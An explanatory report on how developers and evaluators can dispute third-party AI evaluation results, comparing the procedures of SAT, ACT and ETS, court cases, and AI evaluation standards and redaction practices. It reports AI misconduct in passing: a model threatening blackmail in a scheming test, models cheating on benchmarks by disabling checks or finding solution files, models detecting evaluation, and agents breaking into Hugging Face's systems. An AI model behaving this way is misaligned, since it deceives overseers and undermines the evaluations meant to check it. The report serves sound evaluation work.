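# Contesting a third-party AI evaluation result: rescoring, retesting, refunds, review by recipients and arbitration

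## What a third-party AI evaluation is and what there is to dispute

A third-party AI evaluation is a test or review of an AI model, or of the company that built it, by an outside body that reports its findings. The evaluator usually gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* distinguishes tests of what a system can do from tests for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and from reviews of a company's safety protocols.

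A dispute about the result can involve three parties. The evaluated party is the developer or other company whose model is tested. The evaluator is the outside body that runs the test and reports the result. A recipient is anyone who relies on the result to make a decision, such as a regulator, customer, insurer or university. Recipients rarely have much information beyond the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take an expert to interpret.

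There are several kinds of evaluators. Governments run institutes that test models and write guidance for others who do. A network of these institutes has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Non-profits such as METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests what they know about biology, work with the laboratories and often see a model before its release. Commercial firms have begun to do the same work. Benchmark operators maintain a standard set of problems, run many companies' models on it and publish the scores, often as a ranking.

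Two further kinds of evaluator get their role from legislation. A statutory auditor carries out a check that the company must undergo by law. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a licensed or designated body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a market for IVOs that is forming faster than people are working out how IVOs should operate.

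The consequences of a result depend on who receives it. According to NPR, a laboratory that learns before launch that its model is good at hacking may add safeguards that make the model decline certain requests, and one that learns of bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release. A benchmark score determines a model's place in a ranking. A customer may make a contract conditional on a satisfactory evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to do this routinely when they buy AI systems for health or defence. A result can also show that a company has complied with a law, or help it in a lawsuit. Under a pilot programme that Connecticut enacted in May 2026, companies that pass verification can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

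### Three complaints

Someone who objects to a result may mean that the evaluator computed it wrongly, that the test was faulty, or that the score is not genuine. These objections are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence and different remedies.

The first thing to dispute is the scoring. For example, an automatic grader for a mathematics test may mark a correct answer of "0.5" wrong because it is set to accept only "1/2". The risk of such errors is greater when the grader is itself a language model, as it often is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* for automated tests, advises evaluators to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and to take particular care with graders that can give the same answer different marks at different times.

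Errors can also occur in adding up the marks. Suppose a model gets four attempts at each problem and succeeds on exactly one of them every time. It scores 100% if one success counts as solving the problem, and 25% if the evaluator averages over attempts. Both are legitimate measures of different things, so the developer has a complaint only if the evaluator announced one and used the other. In all these cases, the evaluator can correct the result using the recorded answers.

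A complaint may instead be that the test was faulty before any marking began. The evaluator may have applied the marking scheme perfectly to a coding task whose automatic check rejects a correct program. Or the questions may be fine, but the model was not running properly. The International Network warns that evaluators can unknowingly test a model in a degraded state, because the software that serves it may store its numbers at reduced precision, cut the length of text it can take in, or format the conversation wrongly. The average score alone may not reveal this, so evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and look into any large gap. This check is sensible, but a gap does not show whose figure is wrong, since the developer may have published a flattering one. If the run was degraded, marking the recorded answers again does not help, because an impaired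 model gave them.

A more fundamental objection is that a test, even when run correctly, does not measure what its name promises. "Scheming" evaluations, which test whether a model will secretly act against its users' or developers' wishes, have drawn this objection. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts a July 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that many such tests "lack hypotheses and control conditions" and that people often exaggerate their results. In one well-known case, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the chatbot down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Most press coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had kept removing the model's other options until it happened.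 The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, defended the design as a way to show people what the risks look like.

Anthropic ran that test itself, so no outside result was in dispute. But any developer could raise the same objection to a similar outside report. Repeating the test would not settle the objection, because the model might well threaten blackmail again and the disagreement is over what that implies about ordinary use.

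The scoring complaint and the faulty-test complaint are both error claims, meaning that the objector argues the result is wrong because the test, the run or the scoring was faulty. Developers usually make these claims, partly because they have in-house scores to compare with the result.

In a validity challenge, someone doubts that a correctly scored result reflects real ability. The test questions may have leaked into the model's training data, so a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers before. The model may also cheat during the test. The International Network lists models that searched for benchmark answers online, disabled the checks their code was failing, or found solution files left in the testing environment. The evaluator usually raises the doubt after reading the transcripts.

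The division is not always clear. If an evaluator leaves the solution file where the model can find it, the evaluator can say that the high score is not genuine, and the developer can reply that the evaluator set up the test badly. Both would be right, but they would probably still disagree about whether the report should describe the model's behavior as cheating.

### When the low score is the welcome one

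A developer wants a high score on a coding benchmark, but it may well prefer a low one on a test of dangerous capability, such as help with a biological weapon, because a high score can bring extra safeguards or a delayed launch. That preference is an inference from the consequences and will not hold for every company. A firm that sells to computer-security teams, for example, might want a high score for hacking. "Better on the retest" could therefore mean a higher or a lower score, depending on the test and the developer.

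This affects who is likely to complain. Many common faults, including degraded serving, misread instructions and badly formatted answers, tend to lower scores. A developer has good reason to find and report such a fault on a coding benchmark, but on a hazard test the lower score works in its favour, so the fault may go unnoticed unless the evaluator catches it.

The validity challenge can also be reversed, because on a hazard test the suspicious result is often the low one. A model may refuse the questions because its safeguards are switched on, so the score reflects the safeguards more than the model's knowledge. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching. A model may recognise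 a test without mentioning it, according to the International Network, and how to measure this unspoken awareness is an open research question. Leaked questions, however, would raise a hazard score, and the developer would then be the one arguing that the result was not genuine.

### Voluntary and compulsory evaluation

The available remedies depend on why the evaluation took place. Most outside testing of the leading models is voluntary and rests on a contract between laboratory and evaluator, in which the laboratory has the stronger bargaining position. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before public release, but SecureBio got four. An independent evaluation often needs 20 or more, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. Such a short window barely allows a first test and leaves no time for a retest.

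The contract may also settle who controls the final text of the report, and a developer that can withhold approval has less need to appeal. According to Reuters' October 2026 article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, some contracts that laboratories already use can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek the right to approve the full text.

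The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves this arrangement in place. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Each company agrees to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, and Reuters adds that it does not cover how the outside reviews should be done. A company that disputes its evaluator's findings therefore has to rely on its contract.

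The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The law firm Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the audit requirement unique. The California and New York laws that Illinois otherwise broadly follows have none.

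The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and whether it has published the required reports when releasing a new model. The auditor describes whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses the internal controls, but does not test the model's capabilities or give a score. NPR reported after the accord that no law mandated third-party evaluation, which is true of Illinois only if "evaluation" means testing a model. A disputed model test could still reach the auditor indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the company promised outside tests and then ignored them, the auditor might report that.

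Within 30 days of receiving the report, a company under this duty must publish a summary and a suitably redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It therefore cannot avoid an unwelcome result by quietly ending the engagement. Payment may not depend on what the auditor finds, so a refund would need some other ground, such as work that the auditor failed to do properly.

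California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The agency must do this by 1 January 2028, according to the statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Designation is voluntary, and no developer has to hire an IVO. The agency can consider work that calls an IVO's competence into question when deciding whether to withdraw its designation, but the statute provides no way to correct the disputed result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make assessment compulsory for the largest developers. Federally licensed IVOs would assess them every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

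### The remedies

Educational testing agencies have offered human candidates most of the remedies described below for decades, but for AI models they exist mainly as proposals and contract terms.

- Comment on the draft: the evaluated party reads the report before publication and points out what it believes to be mistakes, and the evaluator decides what to change.
- Rescoring: the evaluator computes the result again from the recorded answers, without running the model again.
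- A confirmatory retest: the evaluator tests the same, unchanged model a second time to check the first result.
- A remediation retest: the evaluator tests a changed model to see whether the developer has fixed a reported problem.
- Cancellation with a refund: the evaluator withdraws the result, so that it no longer counts as valid, and returns the fee.
- Review by recipients: those who rely on the result see the disputed score together with the objection to it, and decide for themselves what weight to give it.
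- Neutral arbitration: a person or panel independent of both sides decides the dispute.

Testing agencies can treat a retest as one remedy because the same person sits both tests. An AI developer, however, can retrain its model between tests, and the new version may carry the same product name. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying an evaluator's finding to a specific version, with a fresh assessment whenever an updated version replaces it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as systems change. If a retrained model scores well, the score alone cannot show whether the developer fixed the problem, the first result was wrong, or the developer trained the model on something very like the test. To check the first result, the evaluator needs a frozen copy, meaning a stored and identifiable copy of the exact model and settings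 it tested. Under a voluntary contract, it will have one only if the developer agreed to keep it.

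## How testing agencies handle a questioned score

When a testing agency questions a score, it usually accepts that it marked the answers correctly but doubts whether the test taker earned the score alone and without seeing the questions beforehand. Three American agencies publish their procedures for handling these validity challenges. The College Board owns the SAT, a university entrance exam, and ACT runs a competing exam, also called the ACT. ETS (Educational Testing Service) administered the SAT in the 1990s and tests teachers who need a licence.

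The agencies have separate rules for their own mistakes. After a timing error or a scoring fault, ACT's *Examinee Terms and Conditions* let ACT choose between correcting the error, cancelling the scores, offering a free retest and giving a refund. The College Board's *SAT Testing Rules* (2026), revised on 29 September, allow only a refund, at the College Board's discretion. Test takers may therefore have more say when an agency questions their score than when the agency has made a mistake.

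### From suspicion to decision

ACT reviews scores in response to specific concerns, not at random, according to its *Conducting Individual Score Reviews* (2024). Its statistical checks may find that a student whose score is far above her last one gave answers that closely match those of someone in the same room. A college admissions officer may ask about a score that does not fit a student's grades. Signs that someone else sat the exam, or that the student saw the questions early, can also start a review. ACT can open one for as long as it holds the score, although it usually does so within a year of the test.

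A large gain used to be enough to start a review. In the 1990s, ETS challenged SAT results that rose by more than 250 points on one section or 350 points overall, according to *Court Backs Test-Taker in Suit Against ETS* (Ponessa, 1996). More recently, a College Board spokesman quoted in Applerouth's *When SAT and ACT Scores Are Called Into Question* said that the College Board never flags scores on gains alone. Applerouth, a test-preparation firm, also reports that about 25 of its students a year gain 330 points or more. These students paid for coaching, so the figure does not show how common such gains are in general, but it suggests that a large gain is weak evidence on its own.

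ACT staff first review what they have on file. They may run more statistics or send the test papers to a forensic document examiner, and they close the case if they find too little reason to doubt the score. Otherwise ACT writes to the student, explains some of its reasons and asks her to choose one of three options by a deadline: send in documents that support the score, take a free private retest, or cancel the score. In the meantime ACT normally keeps reporting the score as valid and does not tell colleges about the review. ETS is more cautious and holds back any score it has not yet reported, according to its 2017 booklet for teacher-licensing candidates.

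Any documents the student sends should address the agency's specific doubt. ETS suggests a doctor's certificate or, if the handwriting is in question, samples written before the test. It gives little weight to character references, because they do not explain why two people gave the same answers. ACT passes the student's documents and its own evidence to a review panel, which recommends whether to cancel the score.

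ETS reports a questioned score if even one member of its review panel finds the evidence against it insufficient. The panel consists of ETS staff who do not manage the test in question. The College Board's *SAT Score Validity Process*, a 2020 booklet about the paper SAT, contains the same rule. This rule favours the test taker. Suppose that three members each have a 20% chance of being unconvinced. If they judged independently, at least one would be unconvinced about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). The real figure would be lower because they all read the same file, but still higher than for a single reviewer. The rule also lets more undeserved scores through.

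Under its current rules, the College Board imposes the penalty before hearing from the test taker. She then has 20 business days to give notice of an appeal. If she does, the College Board tells her the basis for its decision and lets her respond. A senior member of the security team who took no part in the original decision then decides the appeal alone.

The agencies also differ in what they offer besides a chance to submit evidence:

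| Agency and document | Who reviews the test taker's evidence | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| ETS, teacher licensing, 2017 | A staff panel; one unconvinced member releases the score | Cancellation with a free future test; cancellation with a refund; sending the file to a recipient; arbitration |
| College Board, 2020 | A staff panel; one unconvinced member releases the score | Cancellation with a refund; free retest; arbitration |
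| ACT, current terms | A staff panel, which makes a recommendation | Cancellation; free private retest; arbitration |
| College Board, September 2026 | One senior member of the security team | Arbitration; in New York and California, also cancellation with a refund or a retest, unless the evidence is "overwhelming" |

ETS offers a free test, but it cancels the questioned score first, and the new score counts on its own rather than as a check on the old one. ACT's private retest is confirmatory, as the College Board's was in 2020, so the questioned score stands if the new result is close enough to it.

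A test taker who does not reply is likely to lose the score. ACT may cancel the score if it has substantial evidence, and will then reinstate the score only in exceptional circumstances. ETS sends the case to its panel without the test taker's account. A test taker who misses the College Board's deadline also cannot go to arbitration.

According to the College Board's 2020 booklet, over two million people take the SAT each year, and the "vast majority" of scores pass without incident. None of the agencies' documents gives the number of scores they question or the number of people who choose each option, so outsiders cannot tell whether honest students use the retest successfully or mostly avoid it.

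### Invalid scores and proof of cheating

ACT may cancel a score if it has a good-faith reason, based on substantial evidence, to believe the score is invalid. It does not have to prove misconduct, and it describes the review as a decision about the score rather than the student's behaviour. ETS also requires substantial evidence that the score is invalid, and has separate procedures for misconduct. Neither agency attaches a probability to "substantial evidence", so both have a good deal of discretion in deciding what qualifies.

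Under its revised rules, the College Board can cancel a score if it finds "evidence" that the test taker broke the rules or tried to, and it needs "substantial evidence" for harsher consequences such as a ban from future tests. Cancelling a score on those terms is much closer to an accusation.

*Scott v. Educational Testing Service* (1991), a decision of the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, contains the legal argument for asking only whether a score is valid. Eileen Scott was a temporary teacher in New York City who took a three-part national exam for teachers. She failed the General Knowledge part three times, had some tutoring, and passed in March 1990, scoring 42 points higher than on her previous attempt. Only three people in an ETS sample of more than 7,000 had gained more.

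ETS then compared answer sheets. On General Knowledge, Scott shared at least 18 of another test taker's 19 wrong answers. ETS calculated that fewer than one in 100 million people at her level, working independently, would do so. On a different part of the exam, which she had passed a year earlier, she shared at least 10 of a second person's 12 wrong answers. The odds of that were slightly more than four in ten million.

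ETS invited her to explain the matches. It also offered her a free retest, cancellation with a refund, review by a college or agency once she had cancelled the scores, or arbitration. She chose arbitration, where the only question was whether ETS had substantial evidence, and lost. A trial judge then ordered a new hearing at which ETS would have to prove that she had cheated.

The appeal court reversed that order. It reasoned that ETS can show a score is unreliable by proving cheating, but can also show it in other ways, even if nobody knows how the score came about. The court said that requiring proof of cheating would force ETS to certify scores it had good reason to distrust, which would harm schools, other candidates and the public. It also quoted an earlier ruling that ACT could not possibly catch every cheat if it needed an eyewitness each time.

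However, the court misinterpreted the statistics. ETS had calculated how often such a match would arise between people who worked independently, but the court treated the result, hardly more than four in ten million, as the chance that Scott had earned her scores fairly. That chance also depends on how common copying is and on how many answer sheets ETS searched, which the opinion does not report. For example, comparing every pair among 7,000 candidates takes about 24.5 million comparisons, and at four in ten million, roughly ten pairs would match by coincidence. Two matches for the same person, one of them at least 40 times rarer than the other, are still very hard to explain by chance, so the outcome was probably right. But an evaluator that reports a match between a model's answers and a leaked answer key should also expect to be asked how many comparisons it made.

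Scott had relied on an earlier New Jersey case about a man who challenged his grade on a real-estate licensing exam. The court held that he had a right to verify that ETS had graded the exam properly and used a correct answer key. He was alleging a grading error, and the judges in Scott's case saw no conflict between the two cases. A candidate can insist on correct marking even though she cannot require the agency to prove she cheated.

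### The duty to consider the test taker's evidence

In 1995 a New York student, Brian Dalton, won a case against ETS, though he got less than he had asked for. He scored 620 out of 1,600 on the SAT in May 1991, when he was ill, and 1,030 six months later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *N.Y. High Court Hears Case of SAT Scores*. The New York Court of Appeals described what followed in *Dalton v Educational Testing Serv* (1995). The 410-point gain exceeded ETS's threshold, so its staff compared the two answer sheets and found that the handwriting differed. A document examiner concluded that different people had filled them in. ETS told Dalton that someone else might have completed his November test.

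Dalton sent ETS a good deal of evidence. He had medical proof that he had mononucleosis in May. He had taken a preparation course before the November test, and his practice results were consistent with the higher score. An ETS proctor and two students remembered seeing him in the room, and a handwriting examiner his family hired concluded that he had filled out both answer sheets. ETS sent the handwriting samples to a second examiner of its own, who agreed with ETS's first examiner. ETS continued to doubt the score, and Dalton's father sued.

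Two lower courts ordered ETS to release the score. The Court of Appeals agreed that ETS had broken its contract, but on narrower grounds. ETS did not have to prove that Dalton had cheated or investigate his evidence, for instance by interviewing the witnesses. But it had invited him to submit relevant information, so it had to consider what he sent. Evidence that Dalton was in the room was plainly relevant, since ETS suspected that an impostor had taken the test. Yet several panel members had testified that his presence was irrelevant and that only a successful retest would get the score released.

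The court ordered ETS to reconsider the evidence in good faith. It would not order ETS to release the score, because ETS had never promised to report a score it believed was invalid, and nobody had yet established that this one was valid. If the panel remained unconvinced, Dalton could still use the other options, including a retest and arbitration.

Two of the seven judges dissented. Judge Levine argued that ETS had considered the evidence, since it had hired a second examiner in response. He also thought the panel had a rational reason to set the witnesses aside, because they could not explain the handwriting. The majority agreed that courts should defer to an agency that weighs the evidence and rejects it, unless the agency acts arbitrarily or irrationally. An agency can probably satisfy the ruling by recording why it found each piece of evidence unpersuasive.

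Ponessa reported that both sides claimed victory. By then Dalton was in his final year at Queens College in New York, so a new review of his score came too late to affect where he studied.

### The menu in New York law

Dalton's rights came from his contract with ETS. Section 344-b of New York's Education Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 344-b. Due process*, now gives test takers similar rights. An agency that decides to withhold a suspect score must notify the test taker by registered mail within five working days. In the notice, the agency must summarise the evidence and the investigation, describe the procedure it followed, warn of the possible consequences and explain what the test taker can send in reply. The test taker can also ask for the details behind the summaries.

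She then has up to 15 working days to respond, and the agency must make a good-faith effort to decide within another 15. It may cancel the score only if it has substantial evidence for doing so, and otherwise must release the score immediately. If it has such evidence, it must give her 30 days to choose between cancellation with a full refund, a free private retest, and arbitration or judicial review. Review by a college, which ETS offered to both Scott and Dalton, is not one of these options.

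The statute does not apply when the agency's own errors or a natural disaster disrupt a test so completely that all the scores must be discarded, and its deadlines do not apply to scores the agency has already reported. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, the test taker may not receive the list of options until seven weeks after the agency first decides to withhold the score. That could be too slow for AI evaluations, because an evaluator may have only a few days with a model before its release.

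Still, the law seems to affect what test takers get. The College Board currently promises a refund or a retest only to people who take the SAT in New York or California. Even there, it withholds both options when it considers the evidence "overwhelming". Section 344-b contains no such exception, so the College Board's policy is hard to reconcile with it.

### FairTest's objections

FairTest, an advocacy group critical of standardised testing, thinks such procedures put students at a disadvantage. Its fact sheet for students under review, *Handling ACT Individual Cheating Accusations* (2026), treats the whole process as an accusation of cheating, regardless of what ACT calls it. According to FairTest, colleges generally infer from a cancelled score that the student cheated, and may withdraw an offer of admission.

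ACT tries to prevent this inference. It generally gives colleges no reason for a cancellation, and its standard letter mentions innocent possibilities such as illness or a mistimed test. FairTest offers no evidence of how often colleges draw the inference. But the letter would probably not reassure an admissions officer who had already questioned the score.

FairTest also objects that the review panel is not independent, because its members are ACT employees, although they come from outside the testing division. ACT defends the procedure on the grounds that it lets students take part before any final decision and protects other examinees and the colleges that rely on scores. This is a good reason to hold a review, but it does not explain why ACT's own staff should conduct it. A student who loses before the panel can still go to an outside arbitrator, but FairTest warns that a student who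 takes the retest gives up both arbitration and the right to submit documents, so she has no further recourse if she does badly that day.

FairTest says that ACT's first letter almost never contains all of ACT's evidence, and advises students to ask for the seating plan, both students' answer sheets and ACT's analysis of score gains before they choose an option. This advice seems right, since a student can't easily judge whether to risk a retest without knowing how strong the case against her is. FairTest also says that ACT wins a large share of arbitrations decided on documents alone, but it gives no percentage, and a high rate could mean that ACT pursues only strong cases.

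### The same person on both days

A retest is informative only if the person whose score is in doubt takes it herself, and if her ability has not changed much since the first test. ACT applies additional identification procedures to anyone under review, and the College Board's 2020 booklet required proof of identity at the retest. The agencies mostly assume that her ability is stable. This is reasonable for most people, since very few candidates in the ETS sample gained as much as Scott did, and a student can usually take ACT's private retest within several weeks. The agencies also allow for ordinary variation. Under the 2020 rules, a retest score could be up to 90 points lower on each section of the SAT and still confirm the first.

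Section 344-b goes further by requiring the agency to give the test taker enough time to prepare. This does little harm when the test taker is a person, because a few weeks of study seldom turn a weak candidate into a strong one, and what she learns is knowledge a college would want her to have. But a developer could use the same few weeks to retrain its model.

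## Answering the draft report and rescoring the recorded run

A developer that disputes a result can comment on the draft report or ask for the run to be rescored, and neither requires a new test. Both concern a run that has already finished, so retraining the model afterwards doesn't affect them. They are much cheaper than a retest and are enough to resolve many claims of error.

### What the developer may correct

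To be fair to the company, Brundage and colleagues' proposal for auditing AI companies would let it correct factual errors in the draft findings, supply context or evidence the auditors may have missed, and respond to preliminary conclusions before the auditors settle them. The auditors should document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers can see what the company objected to and what the auditors did about it. Any remaining disagreement can go to arbitration or a similar procedure, provided this does not delay the audit for long.

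Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft report that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off, and concludes that the model would seriously help a criminal. The developer might show from its server logs that the safeguards were on during six of the tasks. The evaluator should check this and correct the text. The developer might also add useful context, such as that customers will not get the tools the model used in the test, or ask the evaluator to remove a trade secret about training. If the developer believes the conclusion is wrong, it can object and the evaluator can print the objection, but the evaluator decides whether the conclusion stands.

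The developer often knows things the evaluator cannot find out alone, such as how its servers were configured on the day of the test. But it has little reason to point out errors in its favour. If a model scored reassuringly low on a hazard test because it was running badly, the developer may not mention it. An evaluator can partly guard against this by inviting general comments and also asking specific questions, such as which version of the model was running and which safeguards were on.

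Brundage and colleagues set no deadline for comments and do not discuss what should happen if the auditors ignore a good one. The New York ruling in Dalton's case suggests that an evaluator that invites comments should at least consider them, even if it then rejects them. Readers can easily check this if the evaluator publishes each objection with its reply.

### AEF-1 and the limits on redaction

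The nearest thing to a common standard for these arrangements is AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, issued it on 4 December 2025. Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist.

Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 to support letting evaluators choose their own methods and banning payment that depends on the result. They add that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The payment ban matters at the draft stage because a developer could otherwise withhold the fee until the evaluator softened a finding.

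The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, calls for "embedded" evaluators to keep full editorial control. These evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of its senior staff. The company could redact the report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

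The time limit would stop a company from keeping a report from being published by never finishing its review. The list of interests constrains companies less, since a developer can describe much of what it does as intellectual property. A person familiar with past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that what the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

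The letter also cites early adoption of AEF-1 by three evaluators, Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Adoption may improve their own conduct, but AEF-1 binds a developer only if the developer accepts the same terms in a contract.

A harder problem is that a developer can influence a report without changing its text. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent a developer from using future access as leverage over a current evaluation. His example is an invented evaluator who fears that the company will never hire him or invite him back unless his report is glowing. Brundage and colleagues accept that this danger exists even when payment does not depend on the result. The forum's letter asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but neither measure would require a developer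 to invite the same evaluator again.

### Control over publication in practice

Developers have sought stricter terms than their public statements suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

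Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval of the full text and said evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters' sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how far the companies' demands went. But Anthropic itself reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. These evaluators probably have the least power to resist a request for changes.

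Three evaluations from 2026 show how such terms affect a finished report. The first followed an incident in July, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the two groups edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They told readers that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings.

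The evaluators also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is better evidence for Bak-Coleman's concern than his invented example, because it comes from the evaluators themselves. It does not show that they got anything wrong. But a change of emphasis is hard for outsiders to assess, since the evaluators could keep every fact and still move an awkward one from the summary to a later page.

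METR and Redwood had less freedom when they reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. That differs from the practice OpenAI described to Reuters as standard. The evaluators had agreed to these terms for the pilot and said they expected more transparency in future.

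METR got better terms from Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

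METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but cannot check its reasoning. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR concluded, among other things, that it saw no bottleneck that would stop the research from accelerating further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore cannot check that conclusion for themselves.

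Still, Anthropic did not control what METR concluded. In a separate review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

A right to correct becomes a veto when the evaluator cannot publish a conclusion that the developer rejects. METR's contract with Anthropic contained no such veto. A right to approve new evaluators' reports is a veto, even if Anthropic seldom uses it. Secret redaction falls short of a veto, but it prevents readers from knowing whether a conclusion had little support or had strong evidence that was removed. Disclosing that a redaction exists usually reveals little. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret,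 but it could still say that they existed.

### The records that rescoring needs

The New Jersey candidate who disputed his real-estate exam had a right to check the grading and the answer key. An AI developer can do the equivalent only if someone has kept the records. The evaluator needs:

- the model's final answers, including any program or file it produced;
- a full transcript of each attempt, with the commands the model ran and the output it received;
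- the exact prompts, the version of the test software, and settings such as time limits and internet access;
- the answer key and marking rules, and the version of any language model that did the marking;
- the rule for combining the marks into a score.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record enough for another auditor to reproduce the work, including the reasoning behind important judgements. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, also says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that someone repeating a test needs thorough documentation, "from exact prompts to scoring rubrics", and that this is often difficult to get. The Forum is discussing outsiders who check a developer's results, but a developer checking an outsider's results would need the same documentation.

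Even careful evaluators can overlook their settings. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was running SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting to use, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts that the others had posted.

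Published transcripts also let outsiders recheck old results. Coding benchmarks often give the model a copy of a software project with a known bug. Some SWE-bench copies included a history of later changes, where a model could look up the fix. Once people noticed this, they could use the logs stored with the benchmark to assess how much it had affected the leaderboard. They did not have to rerun any models, which matters because developers withdraw old models from service.

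In embedded evaluations, the developer may hold the records. In the pilot review at OpenAI, the evaluators used OpenAI-issued devices that never left its premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. Such control could also make rescoring impossible without the developer's help. METR and Redwood had a related difficulty in the Hugging Face investigation, when they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. Evaluators should therefore settle before the test who keeps the records and for how long.

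### Marking a disputed answer again

If the answer key has the wrong answer to a sum, the evaluator simply corrects the key and rescores the run. Deciding whether a model reached its answer legitimately takes more judgement.

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had to do this for about 1,500 attempts at hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model attacks a practice target to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. A command that reads the flag's file may be legitimate if the model runs it on the target, but it is cheating if the model uses it to search its own workspace for a copy the evaluators left there.

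The researchers used a four-stage procedure. A language model first read the whole transcript and gave a verdict. A simple program then searched for suspicious patterns, such as a web search for the name of the competition the exercise came from. Where the two disagreed, the language model reviewed the action in question again in context. A person decided any unresolved cases and spot-checked others.

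They added the later stages because the language model tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They did not test the model's accuracy independently before they began. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the 22 models under examination. This may not have biased the verdicts, but a rival developer would probably object. CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewing models and gives them the intended solution to each task, which it found made their verdicts more reliable.

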